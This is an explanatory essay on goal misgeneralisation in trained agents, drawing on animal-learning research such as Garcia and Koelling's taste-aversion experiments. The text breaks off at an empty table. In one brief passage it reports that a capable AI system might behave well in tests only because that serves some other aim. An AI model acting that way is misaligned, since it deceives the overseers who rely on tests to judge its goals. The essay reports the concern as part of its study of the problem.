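# Why Some Goals Are Easier for Trained Agents to Acquire Than Others

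## What it means for a goal to be easy to learn

When an agent is trained with machine learning, several goals usually earn the same reward, so the goal it acquires depends partly on which is easiest for its learning process to pick up. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in animals since the 1960s. Rats, for example, learn to associate illness with a taste much more readily than with a light. Which goal an agent acquires matters for AI safety because an agent with the wrong goal can perform perfectly in training and go wrong only when its circumstances change.

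Suppose an engineer trains a simulated cleaning robot to return to its charging dock. The robot earns one point whenever it reaches the dock and nothing otherwise. In every training room, the dock stands under the only lamp, so a robot that heads for the dock and a robot that heads for the brightest patch of floor will follow the same routes and earn the same points. If a buyer then puts the lamp away from the dock, the first robot will still drive to the dock, but the second will park under the lamp until its battery runs out. The engineer cannot tell from the training scores which robot she has. More training in the same rooms would not help, because it would reward both robots equally.

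*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same ways of acting are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. The paper proves that, under this ambiguity, a training method that can return any agent that does well in training can return one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. The proof assumes that the method has no bias towards any of the equally successful agents. Real training methods do have biases, which can make one goal easier to acquire than another.

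### How networks and agents learn

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η sets the step size. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times. Engineers choose the loss, the data and the network's layout, but nobody writes a goal into the weights, and the resulting function is whatever these steps produce.

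In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, the reward is a number it earns after each action, and an episode is one run of the task. In the mazes that Brown and Young (2026) built for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives a picture of a maze and moves up, down, left or right. It earns +1 for reaching a target such as a red cross and −0.1 for every other move, and the episode ends when it reaches the target or after 200 moves. The learning algorithm makes actions that led to high total reward more probable and other actions less probable. Reward is a signal from outside the network that the algorithm uses to adjust the weights, so the trained network need not contain any description of it.

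Large models are usually trained in several rounds. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general collection of writing. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue training the same weights on smaller, chosen datasets, for instance to make the model follow instructions. A customer may fine-tune the model again for their own purpose. Each round starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so training on a new goal rarely starts from an untrained model.

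### Goals as patterns of behaviour

A goal is the outcome that an agent's behaviour pursues, judged by what the agent does when possible goals would lead to different actions. This behavioural definition distinguishes the two cleaning robots. Textbooks often define the goal by the reward instead, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) does, for instance. That is convenient for setting a task, but it gives both robots the same goal. The intended goal is the one the designers wanted. A proxy is something that accompanies the intended goal in training but can later be separated from it, as the lamp was from the dock.

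Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a goal in this sense the behavioural objective. They distinguish it from an objective that a network represents internally and uses to search among possible actions. A network may have no such objective. The robot under the lamp might have only reactions that turn it towards brighter pixels, and it would still finish under the lamp every time. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, likewise count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal or wants to reach it.

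Starting from behaviour is also safer because methods for reading goals out of a network are immature. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model as it moved through a grid. The researchers trained probes, small models that decode information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and its target. But they had told the model which square to reach, so they were locating a known target inside the network, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

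Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, disagree with the behavioural view. They describe goals as mental representations that combine with one another and with knowledge of the world to direct rational behaviour. They point to reward devaluation, a standard experiment in which an outcome stops being rewarding. If an experimenter moves the water in a maze and a rat soon stops running to the old spot, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal; if the rat keeps running there, they attribute it to habit. This distinction is useful, but the test for it is behavioural, so someone who defines goals by behaviour can use it too.

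The harder objections concern how much behaviour can tell us about an agent's goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. All three goals fit the mouse's behaviour, and one can always draw finer distinctions between possible goals. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Here, it is enough to tell two particular goals apart. Placing the lamp and the dock in different corners of a room shows which one the agent pursues, even if it leaves finer distinctions open.

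*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an agent's behaviour in one setting does not determine its behaviour in another, even if the agent knows exactly what its actions do in the setting where people observed it. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Two different internal models of the illness match everything observers have seen, but they recommend opposite treatments once patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Arghal and colleagues note that a capable system might also behave well in tests because doing so serves some other aim. The reliability of a claim about an agent's goal therefore depends on the range of situations in which the agent has been tested.

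### Goal misgeneralisation and inductive bias

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) put this formally in *CoinRun*. Write π for the agent's policy, R for the true reward, and M(R) for a policy that earns as much R as possible on average. The agent misgeneralises if there is some other reward function R′ for which the following holds:

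- in the training environments, π ≈ M(R′) ≈ M(R);
- in the test environments, π ≈ M(R′), but π is not close to M(R).

The agent therefore acts as a maximiser of R′ in both the training and test environments, but as a maximiser of R only in training. The test environments are out of distribution, meaning that they differ from those seen in training. For the robot, R rewards reaching the dock and R′ rewards reaching the lamp. The definition assumes that R is correct, because it would be a different failure if the engineer had chosen the wrong thing to reward.

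Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, since one can always write down a function that assigns 1 to whatever the object does and 0 to anything else. If that function took the place of R′, a robot that spins helplessly in every new room would count as pursuing a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents that ran past a coin to the end of a game level. They rule out cases like the robot by requiring that the agent's path through the test environment be more likely under a policy that pursues some reward than under an arbitrary, unoptimised one. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a failure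 of capability.

A proxy makes misgeneralisation possible but not certain. Langosco and colleagues list two prerequisites, a training environment varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that tracks the intended goal there, and they expect most real problems to meet both. Whether an agent then learns the proxy depends mostly on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, endlessly many wavy curves pass through three points on a straight line, so a learner that draws the straight line shows an inductive bias. In a neural network, the bias can come from the layout of the network, the learning algorithm or the starting weights. Shah and colleagues note that these weights, which are set randomly, can help decide which of two equally good solutions training reaches. Langosco and colleagues expect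 proxies often to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they may involve simpler features or bring reward more often.

### Three senses of "easy"

Much of the vocabulary for measuring how easily something is learned comes from work on classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov first described. An experimenter presents a cue that means nothing to the animal, such as a tone, and follows it with a consequence that matters to it, such as food or a shock. After some pairings, the animal produces a learned response to the cue alone. If the experimenter then keeps presenting the cue without the consequence, the response fades, which psychologists call extinction. The comparison with trained agents is limited, because a conditioned response is not yet a goal, but both kinds of learner encounter several features and come to connect only some of them with what follows.

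A goal may be easy in the sense that an agent learns it in fewer trials. Experimenters measure this by counting trials until the behaviour appears. Ney, Luck and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, pooled studies in which volunteers saw one picture eight times with a shock and another eight times without. They tracked rises in the volunteers' skin conductance, and in the main measure the responses to the two pictures differed by the second pair of trials. For a network, the equivalent is the number of training steps or examples it needs to reach a set score. Comparing goals this way is fair only if the researcher trains the same kind of network on each goal separately and keeps the size and timing of the reward the same.

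A goal may instead be easy in the sense that the learner prefers it to other goals that fit its training equally well. Learning speed does not measure this preference, because it does not put the goals in competition. A better test lets the agent succeed in training by pursuing either goal, then makes it choose between them. Brown and Young trained agents to seek an object of a given shape and colour, then put each agent in mazes with two objects. For example, one object might share the old target's shape and the other its colour. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs and counted which object the agent reached first. They then used some of the pairs to calculate a single score for each object, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The choices were therefore consistent enough to be called preferences, although training had not required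 them to be consistent.

A network may not keep what it learns first. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) showed a small network two labelled characters and asked it to label a third of the same kind as one of them. The network could copy the label from the matching example or use pairings it had memorised during training. To find out which strategy it was using, the researchers swapped the two labels. Early in training, the network mostly followed the examples. Much later it relied on memory, though both strategies had given correct answers throughout training. The order can vary. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), networks moved from examples to memory on a character task and from memory to examples on a curve-fitting task. Both papers studied strategies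 for answering, not goals, but their results are reason enough to repeat a preference test late in training.

The remaining sense of "easy" is resistance to later training. Conditioning researchers measure this by the number of trials extinction takes, which does not always match how quickly the response was learned. Ney and colleagues found in 157 volunteers that skin responses to angry and neutral faces developed equally well, but those to angry faces took longer to extinguish. According to *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development*, a response also fades faster if the consequence followed the cue every time during learning than if it followed only sometimes, so a fair comparison has to hold this constant. Most research supports the view that extinction adds new learning without erasing the old, so the original learning can remain after the response stops.

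For language models, researchers install a behaviour, train the model on something unrelated, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on music and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some of the models had already been trained on part of the music data during pretraining. All the models did about equally well on music right after the music stage, but those with early exposure forgot less of it after the chemistry stage. With the total amount of music data held fixed, moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music at first but better at it after chemistry. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a similar test on two versions of a much larger model. The version with an extra stage of training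 before its fine-tuning lost much less of the installed behaviour, though this result comes from a single run.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), fine-tuning made models behave harmfully, and training on a handful of benign examples then seemed to reverse this almost at once. Most of the apparent reversal came from a difference in response length between the two training sets. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could move the models in and out of harmful behaviour repeatedly.

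## What animals learn readily and what they barely learn

Until the 1960s, most psychologists who studied animal learning assumed that its principles were universal. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015), they expected to discover those principles in any standard task, such as a rat pressing a lever or a pigeon pecking a key. Under this view, called general-process learning theory, an animal that could connect a tone with food should also be able to connect the tone with anything else that mattered to the animal. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for amusement parks, had reported exceptions in 1961, but the strongest evidence against the theory came from research on radiation.

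John Garcia joined a US Navy laboratory in San Francisco in 1951 to study the effects of radiation on rats. As American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) recounts, rats that drank from plastic bottles before a dose of radiation later refused water from those bottles but accepted it from glass ones. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste, so he gave rats water sweetened with saccharin during the radiation. After a single session, they avoided saccharin for more than a month, but they seldom avoided the compartment where they had become ill. Illness seemed to make rats wary of tastes but hardly of places, although the taste might have been more noticeable than the place.

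### The bright-noisy-water experiment

Garcia and Robert Koelling separated these possibilities in 1966. Whenever a rat licked their drinking spout, it tasted saccharin, a light flashed and a clicker sounded. After the rats drank, the experimenters made some of them ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. Over several trials, each rat experienced the taste as often as the light and noise before the same consequence.

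They then tested each cue alone. In one test, the spout delivered saccharin without the light or noise. In the other, it delivered unsweetened water, and each lick set off the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the saccharin but kept drinking the water despite the light and noise. The shocked rats were much more averse to the light and noise than to the taste.

The training resembles that of the cleaning robot whose dock always stood under the lamp. The taste and the light predicted the consequence equally well, so a rat could have learned about either, and only the separate tests showed which. But Garcia and Koelling also varied the consequence, which let them rule out two simple explanations.

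If they had used only illness, a sceptic could have said that sweetness is a stronger cue than light for a rat, whatever follows it. Psychologists call this kind of strength salience: how strongly a cue drives learning, whatever its reliability. Suppose that each cue has a salience s, each consequence has a strength c, and the aversion a rat learns is proportional to s × c. The results with illness then require

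s(taste) × c(illness) > s(light) × c(illness),

which means that s(taste) is greater than s(light). The results with shock require s(light) to be greater than s(taste). No set of values can satisfy both conditions. Nor does it help to suppose that illness is a stronger consequence than shock, because a stronger consequence would increase the aversion to both cues.

This is a double dissociation, a design in which the cue that was easier to learn about becomes the harder one when the experimenter changes the consequence. To explain the reversal, a theory needs a factor that depends on the particular pair of cue and consequence. Psychologists call the effect selective association, meaning that a rat learns readily about a cue with one consequence and poorly about the same cue with another.

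Domjan, whose laboratory carried out much of the later work, credits Garcia with the first convincing double dissociation in research on biological limits to learning. He also praises the design for making both cues depend on licking the spout, which ruled out the objection that the rats had sought out the taste but had merely been exposed to the light. In 1972, he and a colleague found the same effect when the rats did nothing to produce either cue.

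Domjan points out that the experiment's design is symmetrical, so if it shows that rats are especially ready to connect tastes with illness, it equally shows that they are especially ready to connect lights and sounds with pain. Textbooks nevertheless often present it as a discovery about poisoning. Other researchers have trained rats to avoid a taste by following it with shock, but under very different conditions.

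### The sensitisation objection

Garcia and Koelling's experiment lacked an important control group. Every rat received a cue followed by a consequence, so nobody could tell how the rats would have responded to the cues if they had learned nothing. In 1976, Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested an alternative explanation, that shock might temporarily make a rat more responsive to lights and sounds, and illness might make it more responsive to tastes. This change, called sensitisation, requires no learned connection between the cue and the consequence. The shock from one trial could also direct the rat's attention to the light on the next.

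Van Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that this sensitisation occurs. In one experiment, they let rats get used to a spout that set off either a light or a noise, then shocked them and offered them two spouts, one for each cue. The rats avoided whichever cue was new to them. In another, rats made ill with lithium drank less of an unfamiliar saccharin solution 35 minutes after receiving the drug. When the researchers tested both consequences with both kinds of cue, shock made rats warier only of lights and sounds, and illness made them warier only of tastes. Garcia and Koelling had reported the same crossover, but in this study the cues were never paired with the consequences.

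The sensitisation was brief, however. It was absent when the test came five minutes after shock or six hours after lithium. Miller and Domjan could therefore rule it out by using a single conditioning trial and testing the rats several days later. They also gave every conditioned rat both shock and illness, but only one of the two followed the cue. Two of the six groups were controls that received harmless injections of salt water.

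| Day 1 | Day 2 | Response to the cue on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Light, then illness | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Light, then shock | Illness | Almost complete avoidance |
| Light, then salt water | Salt water | Baseline |
| Saccharin, then illness | Shock | Almost complete avoidance |
| Saccharin, then shock | Illness | No sign of learning |
| Saccharin, then salt water | Salt water | Baseline |

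On days 3 to 5, the researchers put the rats in the experimental chamber without the cues or consequences, so that any fear of the chamber itself would fade. On day 6, each rat could drink from a spout that produced its cue or from one that gave plain water.

By then, all the conditioned rats had experienced one shock and one bout of illness. Of the light groups, only the one shocked after the light avoided it. If shock alone made rats avoid lights, both conditioned light groups would have avoided the light, and the group made ill after the light would have avoided it more, because its shock was a day more recent. The same reasoning applies to the saccharin groups. Miller and Domjan used this method in three experiments, and Miller used it in two more, which Domjan regards as settling the matter.

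The one-trial design also shows that the effect does not depend on competition between cues. In the 1966 experiment, each rat experienced the taste and the light together, so learning about one might have prevented learning about the other. Miller and Domjan gave each rat only one cue, and the rats still showed no detectable learning when the cue and the outcome were mismatched. The selectivity therefore affects how quickly a rat learns about a cue as well as which of two cues it prefers.

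Miller then checked whether the effect was limited to drinking, the behavior all the earlier studies had measured. He delivered saccharin directly into the rats' mouths and played bursts of noise regardless of what they did. Rats that had learned to connect the noise with shock froze when they heard it. Rats that had learned to connect the saccharin with illness gaped, wiped their chins and shook their heads. The mismatched pairs produced neither set of reactions. If the rats had learned the mismatched pairs and merely failed to stop drinking, some of that learning should have appeared in these reactions.

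### How poor the poor learning is

A rat might learn a connection between a sound and illness but be unable to retrieve it later. Schachtman, Kasprow and Miller (1984) tested this possibility in *Reminder treatments do not alleviate cue-to-consequence deficits*. Other apparent failures of learning had disappeared after researchers reminded animals of the training by presenting the cue or the consequence again. The team therefore played rats a tone, made them ill with lithium and later reminded some of them with another dose of lithium or a brief repetition of the tone.

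The reminders had no effect. In the first experiment, rats that had tasted sugar water before becoming ill drank an average of only 1.2 millilitres of it at the test. For rats that had heard the tone instead, the tone played during part of the test. Over the whole test, they drank 17.0 millilitres with no reminder, 13.7 after a tone reminder and 15.0 after a lithium reminder, with no reliable difference between the three groups. Five further experiments with varied procedures gave the same result. The tone was an adequate cue, since rats in the same laboratory feared it after one pairing with even a weak shock. The researchers concluded that the rats had failed to learn the connection between the tone and illness.

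Schachtman and colleagues describe mismatched pairings, such as a sight or sound with illness, as needing more trials and producing weaker responses even after long training. Other researchers had detected some of this learning indirectly, for example by testing whether it interfered with learning about another cue. Rats can therefore learn the connection, but with difficulty. A single-trial experiment exaggerates the difference between matched and mismatched pairings because it ends before the slower learning can appear.

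Surprisingly few experiments support this conclusion. Domjan counts about three thousand published reports on taste aversions, but most concern only one pairing of cue and consequence. He estimates that fewer than a dozen papers have compared all four pairings in the way needed to show selective association, and five of those came from his own group. The careful controls make the effect credible in rats, but they do not show how far it extends to other cues, consequences and species.

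### Learning across a delay of hours

Animals can also learn taste aversions after delays that prevent most other kinds of conditioning. Researchers had come to expect little or no learning when food or shock followed a light or sound by more than a few seconds. But *American Scientist* reports that Garcia's rats learned to avoid saccharin even when they received the drug that made them ill 75 minutes after the drink. Green and Rachlin, in *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, made rats ill by spinning them on a turntable and found aversions with delays of up to nine hours. Domjan knows of no other situation in which animals learn with delays of even four to six hours.

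*"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats* (Kalat and Rozin, 1973) proposes that after a rat drinks something new, it gradually learns that the taste is safe as time passes without illness. The longer the delay before illness, the less likely the rat is to associate the illness with the drink. Rats that had drunk a solution only once, without becoming ill, resisted learning an aversion to it for at least three weeks. Rats that drank a solution twice before a single poisoning also learned a weaker aversion than rats that drank it once. A simpler explanation for learning over long delays, that the memory of a taste fades unusually slowly, would not explain this weaker aversion, because the second drink should have refreshed the memory.

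Novelty has a similar effect on people. Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual ice cream just before chemotherapy, which often causes nausea, and they later ate less of it than children who had not received this pairing. She and her colleagues then used the effect to protect the children's diets by giving them a novel food before treatment. The children were more likely to connect the illness with that food than with the ordinary foods they needed to keep eating. So some tastes are easier to connect with illness than others, even though all tastes are suitable cues for it.

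The same system can also make a flavour attractive. Anthony Sclafani and colleagues let rats drink a flavoured liquid that contained no nutrients while a tube delivered fat or carbohydrate directly to the stomach. The rats came to prefer the flavour, although they never tasted the nutrients. This kind of learning can therefore help determine which foods an animal seeks as well as which poisons it avoids.

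Rats selectively connect tastes with illness before they can learn the connection over long delays. In Domjan's work on newborn rats, one-day-old pups learned selectively when the consequence came at once, but they learned no taste aversion when the lithium came 30 minutes after the taste. The ability to learn over longer delays develops as the rats grow, on about the same schedule as other forms of working memory. One theory holds that rats can learn over a long delay because the sights and sounds that occur in the meantime do not compete with the taste as explanations of the illness. The results from the pups show that this lack of competition cannot be sufficient, since the pups were already selective but could not learn over the delay.

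### The dispute over snakes and spiders

In 1970, Martin Seligman introduced the terms "prepared" for associations an animal learns readily and "contraprepared" for those it barely learns. According to the preparedness hypothesis, evolution has made some associations easier for a species to learn because they helped its ancestors survive. Researchers have applied the hypothesis to human phobias. If snakes and spiders threatened people's ancestors, people should learn to fear them easily and be slow to lose the fear.

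To test whether the fear is slow to fade, researchers usually use the same extinction method as Ney and colleagues, but with pictures of snakes, spiders or something neutral instead of angry and neutral faces. They measure the difference in skin conductance between a picture that once signalled an unpleasant event and one that never did. Preparedness predicts that this difference will last longer for snakes and spiders than for neutral pictures.

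Arne Öhman's research group reported positive results between 1975 and 1981, but later studies often failed to repeat them. In 2018, Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments with 1,887 participants and found support for the preparedness prediction in only 10. They concluded that preparedness does not explain where phobias come from.

In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice objected to the review's method of counting successes and failures, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. If every experiment had a 30% chance of detecting one, about 10 of the 32 would succeed even though the hypothesis was true. He went back to the original papers. One paper had pooled six experiments, which left 27 tests. He excluded one test that had never made the relevant comparison and reclassified another as positive, which gave him 11 successes out of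 26.

He then examined the significant results using p-curve analysis. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and by convention a value below .05 is significant. If there is no effect and nobody has tampered with the analysis, the significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and .05, whereas a real effect makes them cluster near zero. Six of the eleven p-values were .003 or lower, and the overall pattern suggested that selective publication alone could not explain the positive findings.

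But the effect was small. Del Giudice estimated that it accounted for about 3.5% of the relevant variation in the volunteers' responses, and only 1.2% after he removed the studies by Öhman's group. An experiment would need between 100 and 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, depending on how closely each person's responses to the two pictures were related. The median study had 54. Yet the largest test in his table, which pooled 292 people, also found almost no effect. A test of that size could still miss a real effect by chance, but small samples cannot be the whole explanation for the failures.

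Del Giudice concludes that preparedness may be too weak to explain phobias but that researchers should not dismiss it yet. The evidence for preparedness is much weaker than the evidence for selective association in rats, and it supports a narrower claim. The picture studies change the cue but keep the same consequence, so even a clear result could mean that pictures of snakes and spiders are unusually salient. To show selective association, researchers would need to find another consequence for which the neutral pictures were better cues.

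### Whether experience explains the readiness

In 1974, the psychologist Testa argued that rats might have learned which cues go with which consequences before they entered the laboratory. Over many meals, an adult rat's tastes have often preceded sensations in the gut, while sights and sounds have more often preceded events in the outside world. If Testa was right, selective association depends on each rat's own history rather than on its evolution.

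Domjan and his colleagues tested this with young rat pups. Newborn rats' eyes and ears are closed, so the researchers replaced the light and noise with the feel of smooth cardboard. They paired either the cardboard or a taste of saccharin with either shock or lithium, which causes illness. Five-day-old pups learned to avoid the saccharin after illness and the cardboard after shock, but did not learn the reverse pairings. Results were similar in one-day-old pups. Domjan considers a strong genetic basis the more plausible explanation, though experience in the womb could also explain the results.

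Comparisons between species also point to evolution. *"Prepared learning" in bats* (Carter, 2016) describes *Glossophaga soricina*, a bat that feeds largely from flowers. Flowers stay in one place, and the bat can learn the location of food in a single trial. But when experimenters rewarded these bats for choosing one of two shapes and kept swapping the shapes' positions, the bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85% of the time.

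Natterer's bat catches insects and other moving prey, so location is a less useful guide to its food. One bat accidentally slipped into a round bowl of mealworms. When it later had a choice between an empty bowl of the same kind and an unfamiliar square bowl full of live mealworms, it attacked the round bowl 20 times and the square one twice. Other researchers later trained four more Natterer's bats to use shapes as signs of food.

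These differences fit how the animals live, but the species also differ in many other ways, and the experiments did not all use the same method. The consequence also stayed the same, as with the snake pictures. Carter suggests testing the bats with another consequence, such as escape from danger. An insect-eating bat might readily learn a location as a place to hide even if it learns the same location poorly as a place to feed. *Origins of Knowledge* gives another example, foraging birds, which tend to learn to move on after a reward more readily than they learn to return to the same place.

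### Reliability over generations

The evolutionary explanation is easy to invent after the fact. One can say that rats connect taste with illness because poison usually has a taste, but one could probably have found a reason if they had connected light with illness instead. Biologist Aimee Dunlap told her university, UMSL (2014), that earlier explanations were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". She and David Stephens therefore predicted what should make an association easy to learn, then tested whether animals would evolve that way.

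The key variable in their model is how reliably a cue, an action and its consequence are connected over many generations. Suppose a fly tastes quinine, a bitter substance, at one of two possible egg-laying sites that differ in odour and colour. Later it must choose where to lay its eggs. Let p be the probability that eggs will die at the site with the same odour as the quinine, and q the probability that they will die at the site with the same colour. If p is 1 and q is 0.5, avoiding the odour always saves the eggs, while avoiding the colour saves them half the time, which is no better than chance. Flies that learn readily about odour should therefore leave more descendants than flies that learn readily about colour.

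A reliable cue does not always favour learning. If the same colour marked the deadly site in every generation, flies could evolve an inborn dislike of it instead. Dunlap examined this in an earlier experiment, reported in her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009). Over 30 generations, she varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how often the best choice changed. Together, these determined whether flies evolved to learn or to rely on fixed behaviour. In a review, *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2016) add that prepared learning also depends on how often the relevant events occur. Even a perfectly reliable sign of danger will do little to shape a species that almost never encounters it.

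The researchers tested the model with experimental evolution, which involves designing an environment and observing how a population changes in it over generations. *Experimental Evolution and Economics* (Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015) contrasts this with selective breeding. A breeder who wants birds with large beaks mates the birds with the largest beaks. An experimenter who wants to test whether large seeds favour the evolution of large beaks supplies large seeds and lets the birds' success in feeding determine which ones reproduce.

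An experimenter can make flies' reproductive success depend on where they lay their eggs by choosing how many eggs to keep from each site. In a hypothetical example from Burnham and colleagues, flies lay 126 eggs at one site and 138 at another. To make each egg at the second site twice as likely to enter the next generation, the experimenter could keep about 12% of the eggs from the first site and 25% from the second, leaving roughly 50 in total. Keeping the total constant matters because crowding affects flies, so a difference in population size could become a second cause of evolution.

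In the main experiment, Dunlap and Stephens created four kinds of environment. Only odour was a reliable guide to the quinine in the first, only colour in the second, both in the third, and neither in the fourth. Carter reports that ten separate populations of flies evolved in each environment. Small populations also change by chance, but a difference that appears in many independent populations is unlikely to be due to chance.

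After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable odours learned better about odour than about colour, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the reverse. According to Carter, the flies for which only odour had been reliable evolved to be more sensitive to the connection between odour and quinine and less sensitive to the one between colour and quinine.

A greater ability to learn can put an animal at a disadvantage, which may help explain why animals do not evolve to learn everything well. Burnham and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which flies that had evolved to be better learners were less successful when they competed with other flies to survive. That experiment concerned learning in general rather than selective learning, so it does not show what weakened the flies' learning about the unreliable colours.

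The fly experiment showed that reliability can cause a learning bias to evolve, evidence the preparedness hypothesis previously lacked. It does not prove that reliability produced the biases of rats, whose ancestors lived in far more complicated environments. Because the experiment used only one consequence, quinine, the flies could have evolved either a specific readiness to connect odour with quinine or a better ability to learn about odours whatever followed them. Further tests on the same flies might have helped to tell which, but *Experimental evolution of cognition* reports that Dunlap's laboratory lost the evolved populations when it closed during the pandemic.

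### Learners that did not evolve

The biases of rats and flies are a poor guide to what an artificial neural network will learn easily, because the network did not evolve under pressures such as the need to avoid poison. The process that produced those biases may be more relevant. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats prepared learning as the result of evolution adjusting a general learning mechanism. In its model, the adjustable settings include how quickly a connection strengthens with experience and how quickly it weakens. The paper compares this with how researchers tune the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, in reinforcement learning models.

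On this account, a learner needs no built-in knowledge of poison to connect tastes readily with illness. It could use the same rule for every pair of cue and consequence but learn some pairs faster. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard equation for conditioning, allows the learning rate to vary by cue. An artificial learner could also learn some pairs faster if its designers, or an automated search over many tasks, selected settings that made reliable connections easier to learn.

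But ordinary training does not reproduce the fly experiment. The reliability of cues in their ancestors' environments shaped the flies' learning, whereas gradient descent changes one network's weights in response to its own training data. Two cues may be equally reliable in that data, as the lamp and the dock were for the cleaning robot. We cannot predict from the fly results which cue the network will use, because its readiness to learn about each one did not come from generations of selection for the task.

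Carter argues more broadly that all learning is prepared to some degree. An animal receives too many sensory inputs every second to test every possible connection between them and what follows. It needs some rules about what to learn, and it cannot have learned all of those rules from experience. If this is right, a network must have some biases too, but the argument gives no reason to expect them to be useful. Selection matched the flies' biases to their environment, whereas a network's biases may favour a proxy over the goal its designers intended.

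Tests before training do not always reveal such a bias. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* distinguishes an inborn response from a predisposition that emerges only during learning. Without any training, toads attack moving objects that resemble prey. Dogs, however, start to salivate at the sight of meat only after eating it several times. A researcher who examined only the untrained dog would see no response to the meat and might miss how easily the dog could learn one. Similarly, an untrained network that treats two features alike could learn about them at very different speeds.

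Garcia and Koelling's design offers a way to study these differences. Suppose a robot learns to seek lamps faster than docks when an engineer rewards it for reaching them. The engineer could then train new robots to avoid the same objects by penalising contact. If they also learned to avoid lamps faster, lamps might simply be more salient. If they learned to avoid docks faster, the result would be a double dissociation, and the engineer would need to explain why lamps were easier to connect with reward and docks with penalty.

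Domjan's experiments with newborn rats made it unlikely that rats learn from experience which connections to expect, but such a robot might. Its network could have learned them in earlier training where lamps signalled rewards and docks signalled penalties. An engineer could check by repeating the test on a network with random starting weights, which is easier than raising a rat without any experience of food.

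## How cues compete for the same reward

An agent in training usually meets several cues at once, unlike the rats in Miller and Domjan's one-trial experiments, which each learned about a single cue. The cleaning robot always sees the lamp and the dock together, so what it learns about one can limit what it learns about the other. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes how results from several laboratories overturned, within a few years, the assumption that an animal would connect a cue with a consequence whenever the two occurred together often enough. Many psychologists had held that assumption until the late 1960s. *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (Rescorla and Wagner, 1972) then explained many of those results with a single equation.

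### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

On each trial, the rule changes the strength of every cue that is present by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

- V is the cue's associative strength, or how strongly the animal expects the consequence after it.
- α is the cue's salience, and β is a similar number for the consequence. Both lie between 0 and 1.
- λ is the most strength that the consequence can support. It is zero on trials without the consequence.
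- ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present on the trial.

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what all the cues together led the animal to expect. According to *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), earlier equations compared the outcome with the strength of one cue at a time. Using the summed strength of all the cues makes them compete, because any strength one cue gains reduces the error that drives learning about the others.

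A cue that appears alone has no competitor. *Beyond Rescorla-Wagner* (Calcagni, Harris and Pellón, 2020) gives its strength after n pairings as V = λ[1 − (1 − αβ)ⁿ], where α is the cue's salience. If λ and β are both 1, a cue with a salience of 0.4 takes 5 pairings to pass a strength of 0.9, and a cue with a salience of 0.1 takes 22. Both cues approach a strength of 1, so salience affects only how long the learning takes.

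The outcome is different if the same two cues always appear together:

| Pairings | Strength of the 0.4 cue | Strength of the 0.1 cue | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
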